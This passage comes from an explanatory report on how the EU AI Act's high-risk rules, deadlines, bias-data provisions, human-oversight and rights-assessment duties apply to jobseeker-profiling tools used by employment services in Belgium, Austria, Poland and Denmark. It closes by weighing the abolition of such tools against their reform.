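Ranking jobseekers for support therefore does not clearly fall under the employment entry, and it falls under the public services entry only on a broad reading of "eligibility". The Commission supports that reading in draft guidelines, which are not binding. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

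An employment service cannot avoid the AI Act's high-risk category by leaving the decision to a caseworker. The European Commission states that human involvement does not affect whether a listed use is high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people, which includes using personal data to predict someone's economic situation. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, however, the caseworker's role can determine whether the restrictions on automated decisions apply. A tool like AMAS could therefore satisfy the Austrian court and still be high-risk under the AI Act.

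### When the rules apply

The duties for systems listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it later, but the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

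If point 5(a) covers VDAB's model, VDAB could keep using it until August 2030 without meeting the new duties, as long as it makes no substantial modification. This could discourage improvements, because a service that rebuilds its model to reduce errors about migrants might have to comply years earlier than one that leaves a worse model unchanged.

### Duties that affect fairness

Providers, the organisations that develop a system, must use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the purpose. They must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. An employment service that builds its own model has the duties of both a provider and a user. It would have to consider whether missing foreign work histories make its predictions worse for migrants. The Act does not specify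 how complete the histories have to be.

An auditor checking for bias may need data that the GDPR specially protects, which include ethnic origin and health but not sex or age. Article 4a of the AI Act, added by the 2026 amendment, allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The first condition, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act Processing of special categories of personal data*, is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. An employment service could probably meet this condition, because synthetic records cannot show whether its model missed more real jobseekers of foreign origin.

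Orrick lists further safeguards, including pseudonyms in place of names, restricted access and prompt deletion. But a service that predicts whether people will be unemployed for twelve months must wait at least a year to see whom it wrongly flagged or missed. If it deletes data on origin before then, it cannot compare those errors by origin. The amendment permits the use of sensitive data but, as Orrick points out, does not itself require anyone to look for bias.

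The EU AI Act's rules on human oversight require the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, and disregard its output. The employment service must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. Polish counsellors could override a profile but rarely did, so permission to override would not be enough to ensure oversight. The Act does not expressly require a service to count overrides or compare them between women and men.

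Public bodies must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. The assessment must identify the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and what the body will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. For a profiling model, it should state whether people who are flagged receive an offer or an obligation, because this determines which errors do harm.

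Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a method for EU-funded AI researchers that an employment service could borrow. Assessors rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four levels, without numerical scores or averaging across rights, so better privacy could not offset discrimination against older jobseekers. However, two assessors could rate the same gap in miss rates differently.

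None of these duties includes a numerical measure of fairness. The Act does not require equal shares of women and men to be flagged, equal error rates or calibration, and it sets no maximum gap. This is reasonable because the measures conflict and the right one depends on what the service does with a flag, but it also lets a provider choose the measure that makes its model look best. VDAB, for example, could accurately cite how often its model wrongly flags people to present it as a burden on migrants, or how often it misses people to present it as a benefit to them.

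Technical standards may eventually add detail. A system that meets the official European standards counts as complying with the corresponding parts of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared. The standards bodies had missed deadlines for the full set in April and August 2025.

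### Abolition or reform

Delobelle and colleagues question whether anyone should build profiling tools for employment services. All the systems they discussed had problems with bias, and developing them involved many trade-offs. They would rather use data to help people build skills and to analyse the labour market. A tool could, for example, show someone with an unusual occupation how many similar people there are, what support they chose and how they fared. They also want to involve jobseekers in the design, starting with people who may have had bad experiences with employment services.

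This proposal removes an important risk, because nobody would lose support over a score. But when a caseworker has 150 clients, somebody still has to decide who gets the first appointment, whether by age, date of registration or personal impression.

Supporters of algorithms argue that consistent procedures can be fairer than subjective judgement. Before 2014, Polish counsellors favoured people who were easier to place, which gives this argument some support. But consistency helps only if the rule is good, and the questionnaire that replaced this practice excluded a third of the unemployed from most programmes.

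The Flemish study offers better evidence for reform. A service that replaced VDAB's model with the low-skill rule would make more false positives and more false negatives about people of foreign origin. However, the researchers chose the low-skill rule as a comparison, whereas VDAB had previously used an age rule, and its counsellors might have done better than either rule.

The case for reform also depends on audits early enough to affect how services use these models. Researchers published their audit of the Danish model in the year STAR withdrew it, and tested AMAS on young people in Vienna years after AMS had deleted the system. The AI Act should make some checks happen earlier, but it does not require services to publish error rates by sex, age and origin.

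Abolishing profiling needs the same scrutiny. Researchers could compare who got training in Poland before and after profiling was abolished in June 2019, among people with similar records. The repeal helped older and disabled people who would have fallen into profile III if they now get more places. But counsellors may have gone back to choosing the easiest clients, in which case exclusion continues in a form that is harder to detect.
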